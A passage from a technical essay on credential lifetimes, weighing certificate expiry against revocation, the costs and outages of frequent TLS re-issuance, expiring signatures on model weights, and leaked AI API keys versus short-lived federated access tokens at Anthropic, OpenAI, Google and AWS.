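| 398 days | 265 days | 133 days | 265 days | 398 days |
| 200 days | 133 days | 67 days | 133 days | 200 days |
| 100 days | 67 days | 33 days | 67 days | 100 days |
| 90 days | 60 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 47 days | 31 days | 16 days | 31 days | 47 days |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 80 hours | 120 hours | 160 hours |

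Renewing more often without shortening the validity period increases the mean exposure. If the site renewed its 160-hour certificate every 24 hours, the mean would rise to 148 hours, because a replaced certificate remains valid until its own end date and the thief would nearly always have stolen a fresh one. Renewing later shortens the exposure. Ristić says that six-day certificates renew after about four days, which brings the mean down to 112 hours. But renewing later also reduces the renewal margin, the time between planned renewal and expiry, which leaves less time to fix a failed renewal. If the margin is *M* = *L* − *R*, the mean exposure is (*L* + *M*)/2, so at a fixed validity period, every extra hour of margin adds half an hour to the mean exposure.

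Revocation can end the exposure before expiry does. Let *D* be the time until the owner detects and reports the theft, and *P* the time from then until browsers receive the revocation and act on it. The exposure is then the smaller of *L* − *a* and *D* + *P*.

Under the current rules, *P* can be as long as 60 hours for a Firefox user, even when everything works. If a thief steals the key to a 90-day certificate on day 30, the certificate has 60 days left. Revocation cuts the exposure from 60 days to 12.5 if the owner reports the theft after ten days, but achieves nothing if the owner takes two months to notice. If the key to a 160-hour certificate is stolen at hour 40, the certificate has 120 hours left. With a 60-hour delay, revocation makes a difference only if the owner reports the theft within 60 hours. Revocation therefore helps most when certificates are long-lived and owners notice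 theft quickly.

Expiry's main advantage is that its formula does not include *D*. Li and Feigenbaum pointed out that a thief may have a key long before anyone discovers the theft, and that no revocation scheme can deal with this.

Owners often fail to react even when their private keys are publicly exposed. In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) matched 945,560 private keys against Google's archive of transparency logs. People had accidentally published these keys since 2021 on GitHub and on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software. In September 2025, 2,622 of the keys still had valid certificates. Ferry and colleagues found only 80 certificates that authorities had revoked, and a stolen key was the stated reason for three of them.

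The researchers sent the owners more than 4,300 emails and received 54 answers. They then asked the certificate authorities directly to revoke 2,193 certificates. By January 2026, 58% of the 2,622 certificates had expired and 18.5% showed up as revoked in Mozilla's CRLite data. The tool checks the dates first, so some of the expired certificates may also have been revoked. Even so, expiry had probably dealt with more of these certificates than the researchers had with Google's help.

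### When the formula fails

The calculation assumes that sites make a new key at every renewal, but many don't. Ferry and colleagues found a single key used in 4,614 certificates over three years. Of the 1,888 keys leaked on GitHub that still had valid certificates, 386 had a certificate expiring two years or more after the leak. No certificate may last longer than 398 days, so their owners must have renewed with a key that was already public. Ayrey and Leon, of Truffle Security, found that some widely used software frameworks reuse keys by design.

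Topalovic and colleagues' own system also kept the same public key in each new certificate, and the program on the server checked that only the dates had changed. In that design, the owner of a stolen key has to discover the theft and tell the authority to stop issuing new certificates, so detection matters as much as it does for revocation.

The same method gives the exposure when a site keeps its key across renewals. If the site replaces its key after a time *K*, the last certificate for the old key expires *L* − *R* after the replacement, and the mean exposure is *K*/2 + *L* − *R*. For a site that renews 160-hour certificates every 80 hours but changes its key once a year, the mean exposure is about 186 days, three times that of a 90-day certificate with a new key at each renewal.

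The formula also assumes that the thief gets in only once. An intruder who is still on the server at the next renewal can copy the next key. Someone who controls the server for even a few minutes may not need the site's key, because he can place the file that an authority such as Let's Encrypt asks for and get a certificate for his own key. That certificate will last for its full validity period from the day of issue. The owner could find it in the transparency logs, but protection would then depend again on somebody noticing.

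Finally, the browser's clock has to be right. A clock that runs a week slow gives a thief an extra week to use a stolen key, and a fast clock makes the browser reject certificates before they expire. Both errors matter more when certificates last only a week. Topalovic and colleagues expected trouble only when clocks were badly wrong. Ristić used to worry about visitors' clocks, but says nobody has complained about the problem in the last couple of years.

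### Certificates that have stopped being true

The argument for shorter lifetimes rests partly on cases in which no key is stolen. When a domain changes hands, the previous owner keeps the private key and a certificate that browsers still accept. A hosting company or delivery network that managed a site's certificates likewise keeps both when the site leaves. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, call a certificate stale if it is still valid but no longer matches the facts. They searched some 5 billion certificates from the transparency logs for stale ones whose keys an outsider held.

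Researchers found that stolen keys newly affected about 350 domains a day, changes of owner 1,200, and departures from Cloudflare 7,700. Cloudflare was the only delivery network whose certificates they could easily identify. These are minimum figures for the cases they could detect. A single breach at GoDaddy accounts for more than 65% of the revocations labelled as key compromise, so it contributes heavily to the figure for stolen keys. The figure for changes of owner covers only .com and .net domains.

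Someone could also create this situation on purpose by buying a domain, obtaining a 13-month certificate, returning the domain for a full refund and waiting for a victim to register it. Ma and colleagues had no data on whether anyone was using stale certificates in attacks. In a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed hands, they found that about 1% had links to malicious software or websites at a time when the earlier owner's certificate was involved.

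Expiry works better when a domain is sold than it does against key theft, because the former owner no longer controls the domain and will fail the authority's check when requesting another certificate. But authorities could skip that check if they had seen proof of control within the last 398 days. Someone who passed a check and sold the domain the next day might therefore get a 398-day certificate more than a year later, and be able to impersonate the site for up to 796 days after the check. SC-081v3 reduces the reuse period for checks to 10 days and the certificate lifetime to 47, which will lower that maximum to 57 days.

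Ma and colleagues estimated the benefit of shorter lifetimes by simulating a 90-day limit on all certificates. In the abstract, they report a 75% decrease in outsiders' access to valid keys, which is close to the 77% reduction in the maximum lifetime. In the introduction, they give a more cautious estimate of 29–67% fewer days on which a stale certificate was usable, and describe even that as optimistic. This lower range would be expected if many certificates already lasted only 90 days.

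The Greek certificate authority HARICA thought this was weak support for going down to 47 days. It objected in February 2025, in reply to the draft that Wilson (2025) had posted for Apple in *Discussion Period Begins*. It first argued that facts about identity rarely change. Many countries issue passports for five to ten years, even though some people change their names, because yearly renewal would greatly burden everybody for a negligible gain in security. HARICA asked what share of domains change owners in a year, and suggested that the Forum concentrate on those.

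HARICA also objected to the threat that Ma and colleagues describe, because it requires a company the site once trusted to turn malicious and to be able to intercept visitors' traffic. HARICA argued that such an attacker could do harm even if certificates lasted five days, and that a new owner can prove control of the domain and have the old certificate revoked. It cited a comment by the researcher Henry Birge-Lee that some observed attacks had taken place within the proposed 47 days.

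Ma and colleagues partly answer HARICA's question about numbers. They found 3.6 million .com and .net domains with a stale certificate after a change of owner, out of 301 million in their registration records. That is about 1.2% over several years, which fits HARICA's view that the problem affects few sites, although the study's method misses many transfers. HARICA's remedy is less convincing, because the new owner has to know that an old certificate exists and visitors' browsers have to act on the revocation. HARICA conceded that revocation with the standard protocols doesn't work efficiently across the whole internet, and put its hopes in the browser makers' own systems.

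The two sides agreed on most of the reduction. HARICA supported reductions to 100 days and opposed only the last step, to 47, largely because of the cost of issuing so many more certificates, and it voted for the ballot in April. By the formula above, going from 398 days to 100 shortens the mean exposure by 198 days, and going on to 47 shortens it by another 36.

The value of those 36 days depends on when attackers use the keys they have, but the formula counts every day of access equally. Cutting certificate lifetimes from 100 days to 47, or even to six, doesn't hinder a thief who empties bank accounts on the first afternoon. But if somebody breaks into a former hosting company two months after the customer has left, the shorter certificate may well have expired by then. Neither Ma and colleagues nor HARICA had figures on which kind of attack is more common.

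## What does frequent re-issuance cost, and how does it fail?

HARICA accepted 100-day certificates but not 47-day ones, mainly because of the extra work. At each renewal, the certificate authority has to sign a new certificate and may have to recheck the domain, the transparency logs have to record the certificate, and the site's owner needs software to fetch and install it. If the authority stays unreachable until the old certificate expires, the site goes down.

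### Renewals a year and the renewal margin

A holder who renews a credential every *R* days makes 365/*R* renewals a year. If each credential is valid for *L* days, the renewal margin, *M* = *L* − *R*, is the number of days between the scheduled renewal and expiry. An issuer outage shorter than *M* does no harm if the holder's software keeps retrying.

| Credential | Renewed after | Renewals a year | Renewal margin |
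|---|---|---|---|
| 398-day certificate | 265 days | 1.4 | 133 days |
| 90-day certificate | 60 days | 6 | 30 days |
| 47-day certificate | 31 days | 12 | 16 days |
| 160-hour certificate | 80 hours | 110 | 80 hours |
| One-hour access token | 58 minutes | 9,000 | 2 minutes |

If a holder always renews after the same fraction of a certificate's lifetime, halving the lifetime doubles the number of renewals and halves the margin before expiry. Renewing earlier restores some of that margin but requires more renewals. *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* (Aas, 2025) recommends renewing 160-hour certificates every two to three days, which means 122 to 183 renewals a year, with a margin of 88 to 112 hours.

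When an outage outlasts the margin, credentials expire gradually. If renewals are spread evenly over time and the outage lasts *d*, the share of credentials that expire before it ends is (*d* − *M*)/*R*, for any *d* between *M* and *L*. A five-day outage would disable half of the 160-hour certificates renewed at hour 80, but no 90-day certificates. With one-hour tokens, a 45-minute outage would lock out 43/58 of clients, or about three-quarters, and a one-hour outage would lock out all of them.

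### Issuing and validating

Let's Encrypt went from serving 492 million websites to 762 million in one year (Aas, 2025, *A Note from our Executive Director*). It first issued more than a million certificates in a day in September 2018, and more than ten million in a day at the end of September 2025, according to its post on its first ten years. Ten million a day is about 116 a second.

Suppose all of these were 90-day certificates renewed on day 60, and every site switched to 160-hour certificates renewed at hour 80. Issuance would rise 18-fold, to 180 million a day, or about 2,100 a second. That is far below the 140,000 requests a second that Let's Encrypt's online status service handled at its peak. The authority acts once per renewal, whereas an online check can mean a request for each visitor. But issuing a certificate is much more work than answering a status query, since the authority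 may have to check the domain from several places and obtain receipts from the logs.

Let's Encrypt's plans are less drastic. Its six-day certificates remain optional, and it offered them to a small group of subscribers first to make sure its systems could cope. It intends to cut its default lifetime from 90 days to 45 by 2028, according to Taylor (2026), in *Let's Encrypt Is Down. Renewals Are Next*, a post on the blog of a website-monitoring service. In May 2026 it switched one of its optional certificate types to 45 days (Let's Encrypt, 2026). Halving the default lifetime roughly doubles issuance for the same number of sites, about the same increase as a year and a half of growth at the 2025 rate.

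In the discussion that Wilson opened, HARICA predicted a steeper rise, with issuance doubling in the first year, quadrupling by the second and reaching eight times today's volume by the third. It could imagine designing for four times its current volume but not for eight, and thought that authorities would pass some of the cost on to customers. These multiples come from cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 200, 100 and 47, so they apply to an authority whose customers all use the longest certificates allowed. An authority that already issues 90-day certificates only has to double its output.

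HARICA also objected to the ten-day limit on reusing a domain check, arguing that owners who have already passed one can replace their certificates faster in an emergency. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt replied that automated software gets a replacement in seconds with or without a new check. The limit matters least for the shortest certificates, since a site that renews every 80 hours could get about three certificates from one check.

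### Recording every certificate

Each renewal also adds a certificate to the transparency logs. HARICA's engineers thought that 47-day certificates would be very difficult for the logs and the services that read them to handle, "unless there is a completely different technology in 2028". They expected crt.sh, a free search site for logged certificates, to struggle even with the existing load.

The total load should grow by much less than eight times, because many sites already use short-lived certificates. Taylor puts Let's Encrypt's share at roughly 63% of sites with encrypted connections. If those sites renew every 60 days and the rest every 265, 100 sites need about 434 certificates a year. If they all renew every 31 days, they need about 1,180, or 2.7 times as many. The true increase is probably smaller, because some of the other sites also use 90-day certificates already. The number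 of certificates valid at any one time hardly changes, because a site that renews after two-thirds of a certificate's lifetime has about 1.5 valid certificates on average, whatever the lifetime. Shorter lifetimes therefore enlarge the logs' archives but barely change the number of live certificates that a system like CRLite has to cover.

A new log design has come into use since HARICA wrote. A traditional log answers queries by computing responses from a database. The newer kind, which follows the static-ct-api specification, publishes its contents as fixed files that ordinary web servers and caches can deliver using few resources. Chrome and Safari now accept such logs but still require a traditional log alongside. Wilson had named this design in his reply to HARICA and conceded that its benefits might not materialise. If they didn't, he said, the gaps between the planned reductions would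 leave time for another ballot to change the schedule. He also argued that nobody would learn how well the logs performed until lifetimes came down.

Another approach is to record many certificates in one log entry. Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues warned in *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) that certificates valid for a single day would overwhelm the logs, and proposed a solution based on Merkle trees, which condense a long list into one short value. A program computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each item, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash is left. Anyone can then prove that an item was on the list by supplying one hash for each level of the tree. For a year of daily certificates, the proof takes nine hashes, or 288 bytes at 32 bytes each.

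The saving is limited because the logs exist so that domain owners can find certificates they never requested, and an owner can't tell from a single hash which names it covers. Batching works best when the certificates differ only in their dates, because one entry can then list the name and key for all of them.

### Automating renewal

Gable and HARICA nearly agreed about automation. HARICA conceded that for an owner with reliable automatic renewal, it does not matter whether certificates last 100 days, 45 or 10. Aas likewise expects no extra cost for such owners from moving to six-day certificates. The extra work falls on everyone else. An organisation that replaces certificates by hand on 100 machines must make about 140 replacements a year with 398-day certificates, and about 1,200 with 47-day ones.

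HARICA had heard from universities, government agencies and small businesses whose old systems would need new budgets, outside consultants or custom code. Some would have to hire people just to replace certificates. It wanted the move to 100 days spread over five years, and pointed to how long websites had taken to adopt encryption. Gable thought this too pessimistic, since most owners would only be running an existing process more often. Wendy Brown, who supports a US government certificate programme, pointed out that organisations forbid changes to their systems at certain times, such as around holidays. Owners can often renew a 90-day certificate before or after such a freeze, but a 45-day certificate may need renewing during it. Gable was unconvinced, because software still refreshes access tokens and restarts servers during a freeze, and he thought replacing a certificate was no riskier.

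Automation can also break unnoticed. Taylor describes the typical case as a scheduled job that writes an error to a log file nobody reads. Let's Encrypt used to email owners before a certificate expired, but ended these reminders in 2025 when it stopped keeping subscribers' addresses. A program that runs once a day has at least 30 chances to renew a 90-day certificate before it expires if it starts trying at day 60, but only three or four chances to renew a 160-hour certificate if it starts at hour 80.

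ACME Renewal Information (ARI) lets the issuer influence when certificates are renewed. ACME is the protocol that renewal software uses to request certificates. With ARI, the software regularly checks with the issuer, which replies with a suggested period in which to renew. The issuer can spread these periods out to avoid surges, or move one earlier if something has gone wrong with a certificate. Aas advises checking at least once a day.

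Let's Encrypt used ARI this way in May 2026, telling affected sites to renew at once after it found that some of its intermediate certificates lacked a required field. According to Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026), the websites' own certificates were still compliant, but some might no longer connect to its older roots without a corrected intermediate. At least one server seems not to have received the instruction. After Google's mail servers rejected somebody's certificate, a forum member in the support thread *Gmail opportunistic TLS distrusting LE-issued certificate* suspected this incident and noted that the owner's version of Certbot, a common renewal program, was one release too old to support ARI.

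An ARI message, like a revocation notice, works only if it arrives. But it has to reach only the site's own server, which already checks for it, rather than every browser that might visit. The old certificate stays valid, so ARI helps to repair a fault but doesn't stop someone who has stolen the private key from using the certificate.

### When the issuer is down

Nobody could get a certificate from Let's Encrypt for 7 hours and 47 minutes, from 18:35 UTC on 21 July 2025 to 02:22 the next day (Let's Encrypt, *2025.07.21 Complete API outage*, 2025). Engineers had been upgrading four servers that translate internet names into addresses, replacing them one at a time. A faulty script set each new server to pass some queries on to another in the group, or to one that no longer existed. Once engineers replaced the last old server, none of the four could answer queries about outside names. Let's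 Encrypt then couldn't reach its databases, the remote machines that help check domains, or the transparency logs.

Automatic alerts revealed the outage immediately, but the diagnosis took hours because the same fault had damaged the monitoring and debugging tools. The engineers had no test copy of the system to try repairs on. At around 21:00 they restored part of the service by entering addresses by hand, and subscribers whose domain checks were still on file could get certificates again. With the ten-day limit on reusing checks, fewer subscribers will be able to get certificates this way in a similar outage.

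No certificate expired early because of the outage. DigitalOcean, a hosting company whose customers couldn't create certificates for some services, confirmed in *Let's Encrypt SSL Provisioning* (2025) that existing certificates and traffic were unaffected. The outage used up about 1% of the 30-day margin on a 90-day certificate and 10% of the 80-hour margin on a 160-hour one.

Two shorter stoppages followed. A wrongly applied network setting halted issuance for 45 minutes on 16 December 2025, according to Let's Encrypt's *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025). On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates when it learned of the faulty intermediates. That halt lasted 2 hours and 26 minutes, according to the status messages copied in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026). Taylor reports that DigitalOcean's customers had trouble creating and restoring databases during the halt because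 those operations needed new certificates.

Six-day certificates have at least 80 hours to spare if the renewal software keeps trying, and none of the three stoppages lasted eight hours. Taylor's warning that they have only "hours" to spare is therefore true but sounds worse than it is. If clients had relied on one-hour tokens with a two-minute margin, the July and May stoppages would each have locked out all of them, and the December stoppage would have locked out about three-quarters. An issuer of such tokens therefore has to be almost as reliable as the service they give access to.

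Re-issuance also depends on the certificate logs, because browsers require proof that a certificate has been logged. *Let's Encrypt Twig Outage* (McPherrin, 2025) describes a log that accepted no new entries for 2 hours and 18 minutes in October 2025 after a fault at Amazon's cloud service. Let's Encrypt's production logs, which ran in several regions, kept working.

### Firefox add-ons, May 2019

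Early on 4 May 2019 (UTC), a certificate expired and Firefox began disabling almost every add-on its users had installed. Add-ons are small extra programs, such as ad blockers. Firefox loads them only if Mozilla has signed them, a rule Mozilla introduced in 2015 to keep out malicious ones.

Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains the chain of certificates. Firefox comes with a root certificate, whose private key Mozilla keeps offline. Every few years Mozilla uses that key to sign an intermediate certificate, which in turn signs a separate certificate for each add-on. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on the intermediate that expired. Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* (2019) reports that between 40% and 50% of Firefox users had add-ons. These users lost their add-ons gradually, because each copy of Firefox rechecks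 them about once every 24 hours.

*Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) found that Mozilla knew the expiry date and had already generated a replacement certificate. But the teams that ran the signing systems believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates on signing certificates. Mozilla had turned off the date check for the add-ons' own certificates after an earlier incident, but Firefox still checked the intermediate certificate. Nobody had tested Firefox with its clock set to a future date.

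Re-signing every add-on was impractical because Mozilla's signing service was not built for bulk work, and people who had installed add-ons from other websites would have had to update them by hand. Mozilla instead made a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one. The existing signatures were valid under the new certificate, so the add-ons would work again, unchanged, as soon as Firefox had it.

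Getting the certificate to Firefox took longer than making it. An engineer had to drive to the place where Mozilla stored the root key. The first few attempts at the certificate were not quite right, and each took an hour or two to test. Mozilla delivered the fix through a system meant for research studies, because browsers checked that system every 6 hours and the regular channel only every 12. The fix went out in under nine hours, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. It didn't reach Firefox on Android, some company networks, or people who had turned off studies or data collection. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) lists eight versions of the fix and six extra browser releases, and the last repair went out on 24 May. Some users permanently lost data that their add-ons had stored.

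No key had been stolen, so the expiry did damage without improving security. If someone had stolen the intermediate's key, this repair would also have made the thief's signatures valid again.

Mozilla was better prepared when the root certificate itself expired on 14 March 2025. Newer versions of Firefox already contained a replacement, and Mozilla's *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* (2025) warned developers that users of versions older than 128 would lose their add-ons. One early commenter on the post was still using an add-on with version 51. Users who didn't update also lost protected video playback and features that rely on remote updates, according to Mozilla's *Update Firefox to prevent add-ons issues from root certificate expiration*.

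### Chromecasts, March 2025

Five days before that, on 9 March 2025, many second-generation Chromecasts and Chromecast Audio devices stopped working. These are small Google devices that play video or music sent from a phone. Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* (2025) reported that the likely cause was an intermediate certificate that expired after ten years without anyone renewing it. The blog mensfeld.pl (2025) explains that the phone checks the Chromecast's certificate to confirm the device is genuine, and refuses to connect if the check fails.

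Google (2025) posted updates for its customers but gave neither the cause nor the number of devices affected. It had identified the problem by 11 March, began sending out new device software on 13 March and expected it to reach everyone the next day. By then, many owners had tried the usual remedy of a factory reset, which left their Chromecasts unable to download the update. A reset Chromecast has to go through setup before it can get online, and setup failed because of the same certificate. Google also had to update the phone app, and that update did not reach all users until 20 March.

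In the meantime, owners found they could complete the setup by turning the phone's clock back to 8 March or earlier. The expiry date had therefore locked out legitimate owners without stopping anyone who could change the clock.

Both the Chromecast and the Firefox certificates had lasted for years, so these failures are weak evidence against short lifetimes. An organisation that renews every few days will discover a broken process within the week, while the people who built it are still around. But the failures show how hard it is to recover from expiry when the fix has to reach millions of machines that the issuer doesn't run.

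### Offline machines and large models

The same difficulty would arise if AI developers put expiry dates on signed model weights. A phone, a factory controller or a computer on an isolated network may run a model for months without contacting the developer. A machine that connects every 30 days to renew its credential needs one that lasts at least 30 days. If the credential lasts exactly 30 days, one missed connection would stop the model. A 60-day credential allows for one missed connection, but by the earlier formula it raises the mean exposure after a theft from 15 days to 45. A developer who publishes one signed release for everybody has to set the expiry period to suit the most isolated user, or accept that this user's model will stop loading.

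Clock errors reduce the same margin. If a machine's clock is four days fast, a 160-hour credential renewed at hour 80 will sometimes look expired before its replacement is due. A machine that has been offline for a long time also can't correct its clock over the network.

Signing the weights again takes little work by comparison. The developer usually signs a list with a hash of each file rather than the weights themselves, as in the OpenSSF format that Maruseac and colleagues describe. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, which a computer can hash in 140 seconds at one gigabyte a second. The resulting list is only a few kilobytes long if the model consists of a few dozen files. To renew the signature, the developer signs the same list with a new date, without reading the weights. The developer does have to be sure that the list is the original, which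 is easy with a saved copy. Even hashing all the weights again for each of 110 renewals a year would take only about four and a quarter hours of computer time.

A downloader who already has the weights needs only the new signature. The program that loads the model still has to hash its copy to check the files against the list, but it would have to do that even if the signature never expired. As with the Firefox add-ons, the hard part is delivering the new signature to every copy, including copies that people got elsewhere.

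## Do short-lived tokens solve the problem of stolen API credentials?

A model provider both issues and checks its API keys, so it can refuse a stolen key from the next request onwards. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, an organisation's administrators can deny a member's access token at any time, and the token immediately loses the access they had approved.

But the owner may take months or years to notice the theft, and a key with no expiry date will keep working until then.

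### Leaked keys

GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, found 1,275,105 credentials for AI services in code published on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before. The total includes keys for the databases, search tools and other services that developers connect to models. The figure is rough. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that a vendor's count depends on what its scanner recognises and how it handles duplicates, and that a detected key may not have been live. Customers can also lose keys they never published. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored in Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and advised those affected to replace them.

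Many leaked secrets work for years. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, GitGuardian retested secrets of all kinds that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

AI keys may do better than this. In September 2025, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (*Keys on Doormats*, 2026) searched the pages of about 10 million websites as a browser would load them, and tested keys for 14 services. They found 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, of which 181 worked. Customers or OpenAI had already revoked or replaced most of the others. The 1,748 working keys across all 14 services had been on public pages for an average of 12 months. That average leaves out keys that were revoked quickly, because the researchers traced only keys that still worked. But it also understates how long the traced keys will have been exposed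 in the end, because none of the exposures had ended when the count stopped in September 2025.

Scanners that read source code would have missed many of these keys, because 62% of those in JavaScript files were in bundles that a build tool had assembled for the live site. The researchers emailed the owners, who within two weeks had taken about half of the exposed keys off their pages but revoked only 26%. The number of exposed OpenAI keys quickly fell by 71%, but owners often didn't revoke the keys they removed, so any copy made earlier still worked. Nearly six months after the warnings, 56% of the keys that had worked at the start still did.

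Leaked keys can be tried within minutes. *LLMjacking in the Wild* (Cabra) describes how the security company Entro deliberately leaked working keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Somebody tried to use them after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes in the fastest case. The visitors checked how much the account was spending and which AI models it could use, then tried hundreds of times to run the models, which Entro had blocked in advance. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) reports a similar test with AWS keys in 75 private code repositories that the company made public. The earliest discovery came after six minutes. Not everyone who tries a leaked key is a thief, though. When someone at the SANS Internet Storm Center posted AWS keys on GitHub, nearly all the early attempts to use them came from a single company.

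Automatic detection can sometimes stop a leaked key from working before an attacker uses it. In a test described in ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, AWS restricted a key 22 seconds after its publication on the code-hosting site GitLab, but only when GitLab's secret detection was switched on. Detection can also fail where scanners are active. In 2025, an employee of the AI company xAI left a key on GitHub that could have given anyone access to the company's private models for two months, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

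### Exchanging an identity token for an access token

Anthropic and several other providers now let customers do without fixed keys. Anthropic's version, workload identity federation, became generally available in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). A workload is a program that runs without a person operating it. It usually runs on a platform that can already identify it, such as AWS, Google Cloud or GitHub's service for automated jobs. The platform can act as an identity provider by signing a short-lived statement of the program's identity, called an identity token.

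The customer's administrator first sets up three things, which Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes. The administrator registers the identity provider with Anthropic, creates a service account (a named identity for a program), and writes a rule connecting the two. For example, a rule might let jobs from the main branch of a company's payments code act as the account "payments". After that, the exchange runs automatically:

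1. The identity provider gives the program a signed identity token, which names the provider and the program and has an expiry date.
2. The program sends the token to Anthropic and names the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the identity provider's public keys. It also checks the dates and rejects any identity token with a total lifetime of more than an hour, unless the administrator has changed that limit.
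4. Anthropic compares the token's contents with the rule. Every condition in the rule has to match.
5. Anthropic returns an access token that acts for the service account.
6. The program sends the access token with each request. Anthropic's software repeats the exchange shortly before the token expires.

The programmer never handles a fixed Anthropic secret, so they can't paste one into code or leave one in a web page. Removing the fixed secret may prevent more thefts than the token's short lifetime does, because the leaks counted by GitGuardian and Demir et al. mostly began when someone put a reusable key in a file.

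Identity tokens are also harder to misuse if they carry a unique ID, because Anthropic accepts each one only once by default, according to Anthropic's *WIF reference*. A thief who copies one after the exchange can't exchange it again. If the thief exchanges it first, the program's own attempt fails, and Anthropic records the repeat in a history that the customer can read. A thief can exchange an identity token without an ID until it expires.

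### Why access can last 90 minutes

A rule can set the access token's lifetime from one minute to 24 hours. The default is one hour, although Anthropic's guided setup suggests ten minutes. Anthropic also limits the access token's lifetime to twice the identity token's remaining lifetime, with a minimum of one minute.

If the identity token lasts for *I*, the program exchanges it at time *t*, and the rule's lifetime is *A*, access ends at

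*t* + min(*A*, 2(*I* − *t*)).

Suppose that the identity provider issues a one-hour identity token at 12:00 and the rule has the default lifetime.

| Time of exchange | Identity token has left | Access token lasts | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 13:00 |
| 12:15 | 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 13:15 |
| 12:30 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 13:30 |
| 12:45 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 13:15 |
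| 12:55 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 13:05 |

Access can last until 13:30 at the latest, 90 minutes after the identity provider issued its token and half an hour after that token expired. If the customer disables the program at the identity provider just after a 12:30 exchange, the program can use the model for another hour.

More generally, access can outlive the identity token by up to half the rule's lifetime, if *A* is at most 2*I*. With the ten-minute setting, the longest total is therefore 65 minutes. Even if the rule is set to its maximum of a day, a one-hour identity token can't produce an access token that lasts more than two hours. A day-long access token requires an identity token with at least 12 hours left, which Anthropic rejects unless the administrator has raised the one-hour limit.

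These totals start when the identity token is issued. If a thief copies only an access token, the exposure depends on that token's lifetime *L* and the time between renewals *R*, as it does for certificates. Anthropic's software renews two minutes before expiry, so a one-hour token has *R* = 58 minutes and a mean exposure of 60 − 58/2 = 31 minutes. A ten-minute token has *R* = 8 minutes and a mean exposure of 6 minutes.

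If somebody publishes an access token by accident, a ten-minute lifetime is much safer than a one-hour lifetime. At a random moment, a one-hour token has between 2 and 60 minutes left, so 74% (43/58) of them would still work after 17 minutes, the average time before the first visitor arrived in Entro's test. Every ten-minute token would have expired by then. One in eight ten-minute tokens would still work after Entro's fastest time of 9 minutes, and half after Codatus' 6 minutes. But malicious software that copies a token straight from a machine can use it at once.

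A program using ten-minute tokens needs about 66,000 exchanges a year, compared with 9,000 for one-hour tokens. The software stops relying on a token 30 seconds before it expires, so an outage of more than 90 seconds can interrupt a program whose renewal is due, with either lifetime. Renewal also requires the customer's identity provider to be working, because it supplies the new identity token.

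### Ending an access token early

An administrator who learns of a theft can archive the rule, which immediately stops further exchanges. Access tokens that Anthropic has already issued under the rule remain valid until they expire, according to Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule*. The administrator can't archive the service account while a live rule still points to it, according to Anthropic's *Archive Service Account*, which doesn't mention tokens already issued.

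If the owner notices a theft immediately, a fixed API key can be safer than an access token. Deleting the key locks the thief out within moments, whereas a stolen one-hour token works for another half an hour on average. The token is safer when nobody notices the theft, and the figures on leaked keys suggest that this is common.

OpenAI avoids this trade-off for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference*, rules set an access token lifetime of 1 to 60 minutes, and disabling a rule or an identity provider blocks new exchanges and revokes the access tokens issued through it. Ordinary edits to a rule don't revoke existing tokens, so an administrator who only narrows the rule after a theft may leave the stolen token working until it expires.

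For programs that call its models directly, OpenAI issues access tokens that last at most an hour and never outlive the identity token (OpenAI, *Workload identity token exchange*). In the example above, access would end by 13:00 whenever the exchange took place. These programs can also identify themselves with a certificate instead of an identity token, which brings back the web's problem with revocation. OpenAI checks the certificate's dates but doesn't consult revocation lists or make online status checks. If a certificate is stolen, telling the certificate authority isn't enough to shut out the thief. The customer has to change its settings at OpenAI or wait for the certificate to expire.

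Most kinds of Google Cloud access token can't be revoked. According to Google Cloud's *Token types*, service-account tokens last an hour by default and up to 12 hours if an administrator allows it. Tokens from workload identity federation expire when the identity token does. Google also issues tokens for AI agents, and customers can bind these tokens to a certificate. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, but a bound token works only over a connection that the agent has authenticated with its certificate.

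| Token | Lifetime | Can the customer end it early? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, federated access | 1 minute to 24 hours, default 1 hour | Not by archiving the rule |
| OpenAI Codex, federated access | 1 to 60 minutes | Yes, by disabling the rule or provider |
| Google Cloud, service account | 5 minutes to 12 hours, default 1 hour | No |
| Google Cloud, federated workload | Until the identity token expires | No |
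| Google Cloud, agent identity | 1 hour by default | No, but the customer can bind it to a certificate |

Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to models from several developers. As of 2025, customers of Amazon's service, Bedrock, could use short-term keys that lasted up to 12 hours or long-term keys with an optional end date. AWS administrators can't cancel a single temporary session, but they can add a policy to a role (a set of permissions that programs borrow) to block all of its sessions that began before a chosen time. The thief loses access, and legitimate programs have to start new sessions. Microsoft's Azure gave each OpenAI resource two fixed keys, so that customers could replace one while using the other. It also accepted access tokens from Entra, Microsoft's identity service.

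### Local and central checks

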